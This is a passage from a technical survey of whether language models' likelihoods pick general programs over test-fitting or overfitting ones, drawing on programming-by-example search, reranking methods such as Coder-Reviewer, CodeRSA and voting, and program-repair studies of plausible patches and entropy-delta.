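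Their prior is the probability of a program given a prompt that contains the seed examples. All six of their models were instruction-tuned, so this prior also differs from a base model's. Some of their prompts ask for a function that works on all valid inputs, and some tell the model not to settle on the most obvious rule. These instructions have already pushed the prior towards general code and towards variety.

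No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically. Chan and Cotterell therefore have a language model write N = 64 plausible inputs. They then put programs that give the same outputs on all 64 into one class, whose probability is the sum of its programs' probabilities.

Agreement on 64 inputs could be a coincidence, and they prove a bound on how misleading it can be. Let err(f) be the share of inputs on which program f differs from the hidden function, under the distribution that produced the 64. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that agrees with the hidden function on all N inputs satisfies

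$$\text{err}(f) \le \frac{\ln(1/p^0(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where p⁰ is the prior. The proof is short. A program with error e agrees on N random inputs with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−Ne). If e is larger than the bound, that probability is below δ·p⁰(f). The prior probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1, so the chance that any program gets through with an error above its bound is at most δ.

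The first term in the numerator is the program's surprisal in nats, so a program with higher prior probability has a lower error bound. In the illustrative digit-sum figures, the general program had a surprisal of 4.1 nats, and the dictionary had 37.4 nats with the tests hidden. With 64 inputs and δ = 5%, the bound is 11% for a program at 4.1 nats and 63% for one at 37.4 nats. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 710 inputs for the first program and 4,040 for the second.

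The bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, including one that favours absurd programs, so it doesn't show that language models have good preferences. It also covers only programs that agree on all 64 inputs, while the search queries just a few of those inputs. The guarantee therefore depends on the search having found the right class.

To choose a question, the search picks the input whose answer it expects to be most informative, which is one where the probable classes disagree. It stops when a single class has more than half of the remaining probability. If the hidden function's class starts with probability p (at most one half) and every answer is guaranteed to yield at least γ bits of information, the number of questions T satisfies

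$$T \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

With p = 1/16 and γ = 1, the search stops after at most four questions, but it may return the wrong program. Chan and Cotterell prove that it returns a wrong class exactly when some class with a higher prior than the right one is consistent with every answer.

The earlier digit-sum example shows how this can happen. After the four tests, the general program had about 80% of the probability and the arithmetic formula about 20%, so the search would stop and return the general program. If a model reversed these probabilities, the search would return the formula just as quickly, without querying f(10000).

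### The importance weights

The search works with 64 sampled programs at a time. When the answers have eliminated most of them, it adds the new answers to the prompt and samples again. The new samples come from a different distribution, so the search corrects for this with *importance weights*. A program that fits all the answers gets the weight

$$w(f) = \frac{p^0(f)}{q(f)}$$

where q(f) is its probability under the longer prompt, and every other program gets zero. For the first batch, the two prompts are the same, so all programs that fit count equally.

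The weights should strongly penalize a program that stores the new answers. Such a program becomes probable only when the prompt contains those answers, so q is high and p⁰ is very low. With the illustrative figures for the dictionary and no seed examples, the ratio of p⁰ to q is about 2 in 100 trillion. A general program should have similar probabilities under both prompts. Weighting programs this way is close to scoring them under a prompt that omits the tests, except that the seed examples stay in both prompts, so the weights don't penalize copying those.

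### Results on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell compared their search with the CodeARC agent, in which the model decides what to ask and when to stop. Unlike the search, the agent could also submit two programs for checking. The table shows results with one seed example, averaged over five runs of the whole benchmark. The last column is calculated from the two outcomes in which the search settled on a program.

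| Model | Agent: correct | Search: correct | Search settled on a wrong program | No sampled program fit the answers | Correct when the search settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13% | 17% | 34% | 49% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 21% | 40% | 38% | 34% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 23% | 52% | 24% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 25% | 33% | 36% | 30% | 48% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6% | 24% | 63% | 13% | 28% |
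| Ministral 8B | 24% | 17% | 42% | 40% | 29% |

The search did better than the agent for every model except Ministral. The largest gain was 22 percentage points, from 11% to 33%, for Olmo with ten seed examples. The best result was 41.5%, for the larger Qwen model with ten examples. These are small models, partly because the method needs the probability of a program under two prompts, and companies may not reveal these probabilities for their closed models. Stronger models would probably more often find a program that fits the examples, but it is less clear that they would choose better among the programs they find.

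Most of the accuracy comes from the first batch of samples. Returning a program from the most probable class without asking any questions was correct 14% to 22% of the time. Asking questions added 2 to 12 percentage points. Without questions, sampling 112 programs instead of 64 hardly helped.

Chan and Cotterell tested the importance weights by repeating the search on 100 problems with equal weights for all programs that fit the examples. The likelihood-based weights significantly reduced the average number of examples for all six models, by about 1 to 2.5. Accuracy did not change significantly, rising slightly for three models and falling slightly for the other three.

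Even the saving may not mean that each search needed fewer questions. With one seed example, runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, but the averages over all runs were between 6 and 16. These numbers would be consistent if a run that found no fitting program was counted as using all 30 examples. The weights could then lower the average by making more runs return a program, whether or not it was correct.

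Equal weights also don't remove the prior, since a program the model writes often will still appear often among the samples. The comparison is between the model's preferences given the seed examples and its preferences given all the answers so far. It provides no evidence that the preferences given the seed examples identify the hidden function more reliably.

### An overconfident prior

A prior is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, classes it gives a 70% probability should contain the hidden function about 70% of the time. Chan and Cotterell checked this for the most probable class at the start of each search. For all six models, that class contained the hidden function far less often than its probability implied.

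The search stops at one half, so if hidden functions occurred at the rates the prior assigns, a program the search settled on would match the hidden function on all 64 inputs more than half the time. In the table, between 28% and 48% of those programs are correct. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a program counted as correct only if a separate tool found no input on which it differed from the hidden function, and some programs could match on all 64 inputs and still fail that check. Sixty-four samples can also give a poor estimate of the model's real probabilities, and on 100 problems with three of the models, accuracy was still rising at 256 samples. But the direct check of calibration also suggests that the prior is overconfident.

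An overconfident prior can still rank programs well. If a model gives the right program 95% and the best alternative 5%, when calibrated probabilities would be 60% and 40%, its first choice is the same. Overconfidence does harm here because the system stops searching before it asks a question that would have distinguished the two programs. Overconfidence by itself would do no harm in a system that only takes the most probable passing program. The low accuracy without questions shows that the ranking was often wrong too, or that the right program was missing from the samples.

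Chan and Cotterell add that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find plausible from the examples, and that the prior might be better calibrated against human expectations. One input-output pair from a contest problem fits many sensible rules, so even a careful programmer would often guess a rule other than the intended one. A well-calibrated model would be unsure then too, but these models put most of their probability on one behaviour.

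### What were the wrong programs?

Chan and Cotterell don't classify the wrong programs, so it is unclear from their results how many stored the examples and how many computed some other natural rule. They write only that the model favoured a "plausible alternative" that the few questions didn't rule out.

Pure tables are unlikely to win under this design because a table of the seed answers would fail on almost any new input, and only 0.3% of the inputs available for questions were also seed inputs. A search that stops before asking any questions lacks this protection. After a new round of sampling, a model could also write a table that includes the latest answers, but the importance weights would then heavily penalize it. Most of the wrong programs were therefore probably more like the arithmetic formula than the dictionary, although only inspecting them could confirm this.

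If that is right, these failures are evidence against the claim that the most natural program to fit the examples is usually the intended one. They are little evidence against the weaker claim that language models prefer general code to stored answers. There is good reason for a model to assign higher probability to a rule than to a table of stored answers, but there may be no good reason for it to favor one of two rules that are equally common in human code.

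### Comparison with human judgements

Another way to test a prior is to check whether it generalizes from examples as people do. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) used data from the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to fit it. Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, proposed concepts in English, such as "powers of two", and translated each into Python to find its members between 1 and 100. A prior then weighted the concepts.

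In this game, the evidence favours smaller concepts among those that fit. Ellis assumes that, apart from a small error rate, the examples are random members of the concept, so each example has a probability of one divided by the number of members. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the seven powers of two are favoured over the 50 even numbers by a factor of (50/7)⁴, about 2,600. But a concept that contains only those four numbers is favoured over the powers of two by (7/4)⁴, about 9, so the powers of two win only if the prior favours them by more than that. Passing tests, by comparison, is equally strong evidence for general code and for code that stores the test answers.

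Ellis compared how well several priors fit held-out human ratings. The pretrained prior was the probability that CodeGen, a code model with 350 million parameters, gave to a concept's English description. It fit the ratings decently after 50 to 100 proposals. A tuned prior, which replaced that probability with a small layer trained on human ratings, fit very closely. When Ellis expressed the concepts in Python instead of English, the fit was significantly worse, even with a tuned prior. The Python version changed both how the model proposed concepts and how the prior scored them, so the prior may not be the only cause of the worse fit.

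He then tested his method on 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, using judgements from 1,596 people. The tuned prior explained 81% of the variance in their responses, and tuning was critical. Ellis calls the pretrained prior "highly sensitive to syntax", and suggests that it did worse here because these concepts can be phrased in more ways. Two descriptions of the same concept can therefore get very different scores. Ellis's method predicts whether an object belongs to the concept by adding up the weights of all the sampled descriptions that include it, however they are worded. This reduces the problem, but the total still depends on which wordings were sampled.

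These results are a reason to be cautious about using raw likelihood, though CodeGen was small even for its time, and a current model may be less sensitive to wording. The standard here is also whether the model matches people's guesses, which differs from CodeARC's standard. Matching those guesses is useful when the intended program came from a person, but people misread examples too.

### Simple hypotheses

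In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) use a prior that explicitly favours short English descriptions. They don't rely on the language model itself to prefer simple explanations, a preference that would favour one rule over a list of cases. The model only proposes hypotheses, each with a description and a Python implementation. They compared this system with people learning 250 functions on lists of numbers. With five proposals at a time, it predicted the functions' difficulty for people better than a specialized search with 500,000 proposals did.

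The language model's probabilities still affect which rule this system picks, because with only five proposals, a rule the model assigns low probability will rarely be considered, however short its description. The system's success therefore suggests that language models are good at proposing rules people would think of, but not that their likelihoods are the best way to choose among them. Piriyakulkij and colleagues deliberately avoided reasoning models, because developers train those to give a single rewarded answer and the method needs a range of plausible ones.

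*Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tested the preference for simplicity more directly, using short texts about made-up categories instead of code. A model reads some facts and observations and has to propose hypotheses that explain the observations. In an illustration with real animals, "all rodents are mammals" explains observations about both rats and squirrels. "All rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals" together explain the same observations but use one more hypothesis.

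The score for a set of hypotheses is the average number of times the explanations use each hypothesis, divided by the same average for the simplest set. In the full version of the illustration, three hypotheses explain three observations each, and the set scores 1. A valid set of five scores 0.67. Restating every observation as its own hypothesis would score about 0.33. That would be the nearest equivalent of a table of test answers, since it explains everything observed and predicts nothing else.

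Sun and Saparov evaluated seven models, including GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI. With one missing fact and a very small set of categories, all seven found the simplest hypothesis more than 80% of the time. With more categories and several missing facts, accuracy fell considerably, and the models often gave hypotheses that explained every observation but were not the simplest. Worked examples in the prompt and RLVR helped only moderately. The test measured what the models wrote, not the probabilities they would assign to the simple and complicated answers, so a model that never writes "all rodents are mammals" may still assign it a higher probability than the longer list when given both.

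## Does ranking by likelihood find the correct program among many samples?

Unlike programming by example, most code generation starts from a description of the task. A developer can sample N programs, compute each one's log-probability given the description, and return the most likely program. This helps only if some samples are better than others and the better ones tend to have higher log-probabilities.

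The samples certainly vary. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval problems along with OpenAI's Codex, measures success with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples passes a problem's tests. If c of n samples pass, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that k samples, drawn from the n without replacement, all fail. On three example problems, a single sample from a 12-billion-parameter Codex model passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 independent samples, at least one success is almost certain on the first two problems, and there is about a 39% chance of one on the third. A ranking method has to find that success. Its accuracy should be above that of a random choice among the samples, and it can at best match an *oracle* that always picks a passing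 program if there is one.

Nearly all of these experiments compare programs that pass hidden tests with programs that fail them. Most of the failing programs probably contain ordinary mistakes, since the model can't store the answers to tests it can't read. The results therefore show how well likelihood separates correct programs from failing ones. They are only indirect evidence of how well it would separate general programs from test-fitting ones.

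### Adding log-probabilities or averaging them

A program's score can be the sum or the average of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the choice can change which program ranks first. Suppose a chain of special-case branches has 60 tokens with an average surprisal (negative log-probability) of 0.2 nats, and a general one-line program has 15 tokens with an average of 0.5 nats. The total surprisal is 12 nats for the chain and 7.5 for the general program, so the general program is about 90 times as probable under the model and ranks first by the sum. The chain ranks first by the average because most of its tokens repeat a pattern that the model can easily continue.

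The digit-sum example has the same problem. With the tests in the prompt, the illustrative surprisals totaled 4.1 nats for the general program and 5.9 for the dictionary. But the general program has 14 tokens after `return` and the dictionary has 26, counting each digit as a token, so their averages are 0.29 and 0.23 nats per token. Ranking by average therefore puts the dictionary first. More tests lower the dictionary's average further, because each entry the model copies adds tokens at about 0.05 nats each. If the prompt omits the tests, the dictionary averages 1.4 nats per token, and the general program ranks first by both total and average.

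Averaging is still useful because the sum penalizes length. Suppose a lazy solution, `return 0`, has two tokens at 3 nats each, and a correct solution has 60 tokens at 0.3 nats each. The totals are 6 and 18 nats, so the sum favours the lazy solution by a factor of about 160,000. Averaging avoids this error but favours repetitive code.

### Results with early code models

Cao, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation*, trace ranking by likelihood to the Codex paper. Such ranking doesn't always help. In one experiment in *Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (2022), ranking programs by the probabilities the model gave them was slightly worse than not ranking them at all. The model that wrote and ranked the programs, GPT-Neo, had only 125 million parameters, and its top-ranked program was correct 1% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about stronger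 models.

In *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023) tested three Codex models and two of Meta's Llama models on HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic Python problems) and a cleaned-up subset of MBPP. They sampled 125 programs for each problem, then repeatedly drew random subsets of 25 and chose one program from each. Choosing the program with the highest mean log-probability was more accurate than choosing at random in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The average gain was only 2.7 percentage points, but the strongest Codex model gained 10 points on HumanEval, from 43.5% to 53.9%.

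The same model was the exception on MBPP. Choosing a sample at random gave a correct program 53.6% of the time, while choosing the one with the highest mean log-probability did so 51.2% of the time. Another table in the paper gives 41.6% instead of 51.2% for what appears to be the same experiment, so the size of the gap is unclear, but both figures are below random choice. Jain and colleagues' own method reached 59.4%. It favours programs that share many tokens with the other samples, and gives more weight to tokens and programs to which the model assigns a high probability.

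As the number of samples on MBPP grew from 5 to 100, accuracy with mean log-probability fell sharply and was soon worse than random choice, while the token-overlap methods held steady. Jain and colleagues suspect that mean log-probability tends to select degenerate text. This fits the arithmetic above, since repetitive text has a low average surprisal and a larger set of samples is more likely to include an extreme case, which the ranking then puts first.

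In program repair, wrong answers can also score higher than right ones. *Repair Is Nearly Generation* (Joshi, Cambronero and colleagues, 2022) describes RING, a system that uses Codex to fix small mistakes such as syntax errors and ranks the proposed repairs by mean log-probability. For Excel formulas, the top-ranked repair was right 82% of the time, and at least one of 50 repairs was right 92% of the time. For PowerShell, a command language from Microsoft, the figures were 10% and 27%. Successful repairs clearly tended to score higher than failed ones in Excel and C, but in PowerShell the most common scores were higher for failures than for successes.

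The inversion is limited evidence against likelihood because it compares repairs of different commands. The score could still rank several repairs of the same command correctly. Only about 21 of the 208 PowerShell repairs succeeded, and success required an exact match with the accepted answer on a programming forum, so some of the "failures" may have been valid fixes. However, Joshi and colleagues found that RING often made fewer edits to PowerShell commands than the correct fix needed. A model can assign very high probability to text it copies from a broken command, so leaving the bug in place could raise the score. If that happened, the problem is the same as with copied test answers.

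### Adding the probability of the task

A program can be probable because it suits the task or because it is common everywhere. Coder-Reviewer, a ranking method from 2022, tries to separate these by also asking how probable the task description is once the model has read the program. With d for the description, x for the program and |·| for length in tokens, *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) gives the score as

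$$\alpha\,\frac{\log p(d \mid x)}{|d|} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\log p(x \mid d)}{|x|}$$

where α sets the balance between the two. The first term is the "reviewer" and the second is the "coder", which is the usual mean log-probability. The reviewer's score also depends on how the prompt asks for the description, and *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (2023) includes a hand-written reviewer prompt for instruction-tuned models.

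If a model's probabilities were fully consistent with each other, Bayes' rule would give

$$\log p(d \mid x) = \log p(x \mid d) - \log p(x) + \log p(d)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate. So apart from the adjustment for length, the reviewer subtracts the program's log-probability in the absence of any task. This should work against a trivial program like `return 0`, which would be a plausible answer to many descriptions. The reviewer therefore works partly by cancelling the general preference for common code.

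The reviewer might also help against test-fitting. A reader given only the dictionary `{0: 0, 7: 7, 38: 11, 4096: 19}` would need some thought to guess that the task was a digit sum, while the general program makes it fairly obvious. But if the description includes the tests, the dictionary makes them very easy to predict, and the general program may lose its advantage. The reviewer should therefore score only the part of the prompt that describes the task in words.

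In Jain and colleagues' experiments, Coder-Reviewer was more accurate than mean log-probability in 13 of the 15 combinations. On MBPP with the strongest Codex model, where mean log-probability failed, the reviewer alone chose a correct program 63.1% of the time, more often than any other method they tried there. This suggests that the samples with the highest mean log-probability often had little to do with the task.

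The reviewer helps less reliably with newer models. Cao and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the older benchmarks, and BigCodeBench has harder tasks with more complex instructions. They sampled ten programs per problem and ranked them by summed rather than averaged log-probability, because averaging can introduce biases of its own. Likelihood alone was better than random choice in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain over all 12 was 2.5 percentage points. Adding the reviewer improved on likelihood alone in nine. But with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on MBPP+, the reviewer lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 69.6%, below the 74.3% for random choice.

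Likelihood alone did worst on BigCodeBench with the smallest Llama model, where it picked a correct program 10.1% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. Some complex instructions need long programs, so the summed score may have favoured shorter programs that left out part of the task. Cao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Their own method, CodeRSA, borrows an idea from linguistics. Listeners interpret a sentence partly by considering what else the speaker could have said. The model first writes a description dᵢ of what each candidate xᵢ does. For two candidates i and j, CodeRSA then computes

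$$\Delta_{ij} = \left[\log p(x_i \mid d_0) - \log p(x_i \mid d_j)\right] - \left[\log p(x_j \mid d_0) - \log p(x_j \mid d_i)\right]$$

where d₀ is the original instruction. Candidate i wins if the result is positive, which means that the original instruction, compared with the rival's description, raises the probability of xᵢ more than it raises that of xⱼ in the reverse comparison. If a program is equally probable under every description, its two terms cancel. The final score combines a candidate's share of wins with its average log-probability over all the descriptions, after putting both on the same scale.

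CodeRSA was the best of the tested methods in 10 of the 12 combinations. Summed over all 12, it achieved about 31% of an oracle's improvement over random choice, while likelihood alone achieved about 10%. It was slower, taking 3.16 seconds per problem in one setting compared with 0.22 for likelihood.

Of CodeRSA's parts, the average over all descriptions comes closest to measuring how natural a program is, regardless of the exact request. Used alone, it was worse than random choice in 7 of the 12 combinations, although in one of them by only 0.1 points. But adding it to the share of wins improved accuracy every time. A general preference for probable code seems useful here as a supplement to evidence about the task, but a poor way to choose on its own.

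Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, is a harder case. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten samples per problem by mean log-probability with six models. On one benchmark, the top-ranked program was right 35.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for *greedy decoding*, which writes a single program by taking the most probable token at each step. On a second benchmark, ranking scored 39.9% and greedy decoding 45.5%. Coder-Reviewer did about as badly as mean log-probability on both.

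Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between Verilog and the languages that dominate training data. This doesn't fully explain it, because three of the six models had extra training on Verilog, and all three also lost accuracy on the first benchmark. Greedy decoding is harder to beat than random choice, because it already avoids most improbable tokens. Ranking by likelihood could therefore have done better than picking a sample at random and still done worse than greedy decoding.

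### Running the programs

Running the candidate programs gives much stronger evidence of which are correct than their likelihood does. If the task comes with some tests, a system can discard the programs that fail them. If the task comes only with inputs and no correct outputs, the system can hold a vote by running every program on those inputs and choosing one whose outputs match those of the most other programs.

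*DOCE* (Li, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods with likelihood, averaged per token, on the same 50 programs per problem from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-tuned coding model. The table shows how often the chosen program passed the final tests, which were more extensive than the tests given with the task. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming-contest problems.

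| Method of choosing | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.2% | 41.9% | 13.3% |
| Likelihood | 38.7% | 42.6% | 16.3% |
| Coder-Reviewer | 40.5% | 43.1% | 15.9% |
| Voting | 49.5% | 57.8% | 23.7% |
| Given tests | 59.7% | 60.8% | 29.6% |
| Given tests and likelihood | 60.4% | 59.7% | 32.5% |
| Given tests and voting | 70.1% | 69.3% | 38.7% |
| Given tests, voting and likelihood | 70.6% | 69.2% | 33.4% |
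| Oracle | 76.2% | 72.0% | 44.1% |

Likelihood adds little once the system has run the given tests. Choosing the most probable passing program instead of the first one raised accuracy by 0.7 points on HumanEval+ and 2.9 on LiveCodeBench, but lowered it by 1.1 on MBPP+. Voting among the passing programs added between 8 and 11 points. Adding likelihood to tests and voting made almost no difference on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and reduced accuracy by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench. The combined score multiplies the votes by the per-token probability, so a program with very predictable text can beat one that agrees with more of the other programs. These results are for one fairly old model, and likelihood might help more with a better-calibrated one.

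The voting figures are somewhat inflated, because the system could use the inputs of the final tests, though not their answers, whereas a user would have to generate suitable inputs. Voting also depends on the model's prior, so its advantage over likelihood doesn't show that the prior is useless. The share of samples that behave in a certain way estimates the total probability the model gives to all programs with that behaviour.

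Suppose the model can write a correct program in 40 different ways, each with a probability of 1%, and a wrong program in only one way, with a probability of 5%. Likelihood ranks the wrong program first because it is the most probable single text. But the correct behaviour has a total probability of 40%, so with enough samples it will almost certainly win the vote. For this reason, Chan and Cotterell grouped programs by their outputs before comparing probabilities. Adding likelihood to a vote changes little partly because a program's probability already affects how often it appears.

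Voting can reject a test-fitting program only if some of the inputs are outside the given tests. Even then, the test-fitting program would win if it and others that fail in the same way outnumbered the correct programs among the samples.

### Generated tests and confidence

If a task comes without tests, the model can write some. *Toward Trustworthy Neural Program Synthesis* (Li, Key and Ellis, 2022) sampled 100 programs and 100 sets of checks per problem from Codex. Some checks gave an input with its expected output, and others stated a property of the output, such as its length. A small statistical model then estimated each program's chance of being correct from the checks it passed, the number of other programs with the same results, and its mean log-probability. With the largest Codex model on HumanEval, the top-ranked program was correct 85.7% of the time, compared with 37.5% for random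 choice and 92.1% for the oracle. On MBPP, the figures were 70.5%, 44.6% and 84.8%. HumanEval descriptions sometimes include example inputs and outputs, so some of the generated tests were already in the description.

The quality of generated tests depends on the model that writes them. Yang and colleagues tried CodeT, which groups programs by their test results and scores each group by the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass. Over nine models on the first Verilog benchmark, accuracy was 54.7% when each model wrote its own tests, barely above the 54.0% for greedy decoding. It rose to 59.2% when OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the tests.

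A system that estimates its chance of being right can also decline to answer when that estimate is low. With a high enough threshold, the system built by Li, Key and Ellis returned no wrong programs on HumanEval, but the share of solvable problems for which it returned a correct program fell from 93.4% to 44.4%. At 90% precision, that share was 90.7%. Such thresholds require good calibration, and Codex's raw per-token likelihoods were much less well calibrated than the combined estimates. A developer who rejected programs below some likelihood would therefore have a poor idea of the resulting error rate.

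Instruction tuning changes a model's probabilities, so it could also change how well they rank programs. The average gains over random choice were similar in the two large comparisons. Jain and colleagues found a gain of 2.7 points with Codex and early Llama models, which were mostly or entirely base models, and Cao and colleagues found a gain of 2.5 points with instruction-tuned models. But the two studies used different benchmarks, and Jain and colleagues used averaged scores while Cao and colleagues used summed ones. Measuring the effect of tuning would require ranking the same programs with one model before and after tuning.

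### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

A model can also favour probable programs while it generates them. In 2025, Karan and Du proposed sampling from a *sharpened* version of a base model's distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α greater than 1:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_y p(y)^\alpha}$$

With α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows, it approaches always returning the program with the highest summed log-probability. If the general program is four times as probable as the arithmetic formula, then with α = 4 it becomes 256 times as probable. Sharpening never changes which of two programs is more probable, so if the formula is wrongly four times as probable, sharpening increases its advantage by the same amount.

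Sharpening complete programs differs from lowering the *temperature*, the usual setting for making a model favour probable tokens. Suppose a model can start a function with two openings. The first has probability 0.6 and ten equally probable endings, and the second has probability 0.4 and one certain ending. A temperature of 1/4 raises each token's probability to the fourth power before rescaling, so the model chooses the first opening about 84% of the time. Sharpening complete programs with α = 4 selects the second opening about 99.5% of the time, because its one complete program has probability 0.4, while each of the other ten has probability 0.06. The difference matters for a model that often starts well and then has no good way to continue.

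When tests are available, the best results may come from sampling at high temperatures, which gives less weight to likelihood. Li, Fernandes and colleagues found that selection by tests and voting worked best at temperatures of 1.6 to 1.8 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and 1.2 to 1.4 on LiveCodeBench. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, which makes individual samples worse but increases the chance that at least one is right. They also weaken any preference for general code. If we approximate a temperature of 1.6 by raising the probabilities of complete programs to the power 1/1.6, a sixfold preference for the general program over the dictionary falls to about threefold.

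## Can likelihood separate correct programs from wrong ones that pass the same tests?

The ranking experiments mostly compared programs that pass hidden tests with programs that fail them. *Automated program repair* offers a closer test of the naturalness prior, because it produces right and wrong programs that pass the same tests. A repair tool starts with a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It tries many small changes to the code, called patches, and runs the tests on each patched version. A patch that passes every test is a *plausible patch*. Tools often find several for the same bug, and because the bugs usually come from real projects, researchers can compare each patch with the developer's fix. *ComPass* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which a plausible patch is correct if it is semantically equivalent to the fix the developer intended, and overfitting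 if it is not.

In program repair research, "overfitting" covers any incorrect program that passes the tests, so the term is broader than test-fitting. It would include both the arithmetic formula and the digit-sum function that stores only the answer for 4096.

Researchers recognized the problem in 2015. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, recounts that Qi and colleagues found that most patches reported by early repair tools were incorrect, and that Smith and colleagues traced overfitting to the tests used for the repair. Overfitting remains common. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, assembled two collections of plausible patches. One contained 819 patches for 92 bugs, produced by ten traditional tools, and 129 of the patches were correct. The other contained 170 patches for 50 bugs, produced by RepairLLaMA,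 a tool based on a language model, and 63 were correct.

Prophet, a repair system that Long and Rinard published in 2016, was an early attempt to add a learned preference. It learns a model of correct code from human patches and uses it to rank candidate patches before running the tests. Long and Rinard built that model for repair, whereas a general language model learns to predict all kinds of code, including buggy code, so it is less obvious that its probabilities would favour correct patches.

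### Average surprisal of correct and plausible patches

Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022), in *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this with nine models of 125 million to 20 billion parameters. The models rewrote a whole function, filled in a missing block of code, or wrote a single replacement line. Each model generated 200 patches per bug. The researchers recorded each patch's mean surprisal per token and inspected by hand the plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests.

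The table averages their results over the models that used each method. Defects4J is a standard collection of bugs from open-source Java projects, and QuixBugs contains 40 short, classic programming problems, each with a bug. Each model's figures cover only the bugs it patched correctly at least once.

| Method and bugs | Correct patches | Plausible patches | Patches that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
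| Whole function, Defects4J | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Whole function, QuixBugs | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Missing block, Defects4J | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Missing block, QuixBugs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Single line, Defects4J | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Single line, QuixBugs | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

Correct patches had lower average surprisal than plausible ones (wrong patches that pass the tests) in 26 of the 32 combinations of model, method and dataset. Three combinations were tied and three went the other way. But the gap was small: for single lines in Defects4J, correct and plausible patches differed by 0.05 per token, while plausible and failing patches differed by 0.23. Likelihood was therefore much better at predicting whether a patch would pass the tests than whether a passing patch was correct.

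The real gap may be wider than the one in the table. Correct patches are plausible by definition, so the plausible column may include them. If half of the plausible patches were correct, the average for the wrong ones would be twice as far from the correct average as the plausible average is.

However, the averages also pool patches for different bugs, which alone could create a gap between correct and wrong patches. A model probably writes more correct patches for bugs with predictable fixes. That would lower the average surprisal of correct patches even if likelihood were useless for choosing between two patches for the same bug.

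Xia and colleagues also used surprisal to decide which patches to test first. With the five most successful models, this found correct patches sooner than testing in random order, and summed surprisal worked slightly better than mean surprisal. But most candidates fail the tests, so much of the gain could come from putting failing patches last. Ranking also cannot help when every patch that passes the tests is wrong. When Codex rewrote whole functions from Defects4J 1.2, it produced a patch that passed the tests for 102 bugs but a correct one for only 63.

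### Entropy-delta

Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, took up the idea, suggested earlier by Ray and colleagues, that entropy could guide repair. They score a patch by how much it changes the entropy of the code it replaces, and call this *entropy-delta*:

$$\Delta E = E(\text{original code}) - E(\text{patched code})$$

Entropy-delta is the entropy of the original, buggy line minus the entropy of its replacement. To measure both, researchers hide the buggy line from a language model, give it the code before and after the gap, and score each line in that gap. If the original has an entropy of 1.0 and the replacement 0.5, entropy-delta is +0.5, which means that the patch made the code more natural. For a deletion, the replacement is a blank line, and for an insertion, the original line is blank.

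Subtracting the original code's entropy does not change the order of patches that replace the same line, because they all have the same original entropy. The subtraction matters when patches change different parts of a program, because code in some places is harder to predict than in others.

Yang and colleagues tried three models that can fill a gap using the code on both sides: InCoder (6.7 billion parameters), StarCoder (15.5 billion), and Code Llama (7 billion). InCoder was the best at finding buggy lines, so they used it to rank patches.

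Their main example is Chart-4, a Defects4J bug in a charting library. The program reads an object's annotations without checking that the object exists, so it can crash. The developer added the check `if (r != null)` and changed the line inside it. The comparison patches came from TBar, a tool that fills in templates for common kinds of fixes.

| Patch for Chart-4 | Result | Entropy-delta |
|---|---|---|
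| Developer's fix, which TBar can also produce | Correct | +0.25 |
| TBar's 1st patch | Fails the tests | −0.39 |
| TBar's 19th patch | Plausible but wrong | −1.18 |

The 19th patch stops the crash but doesn't do what the developer intended. TBar normally stops at the first patch that passes the tests, so it would return this one. If it continues, it reaches the correct patch on its 70th attempt. Entropy-delta ranks the correct patch well above the 19th. It also ranks the failing patch above the 19th, which makes it an unreliable substitute for tests. This error doesn't matter if the tests have already removed the failing patch.

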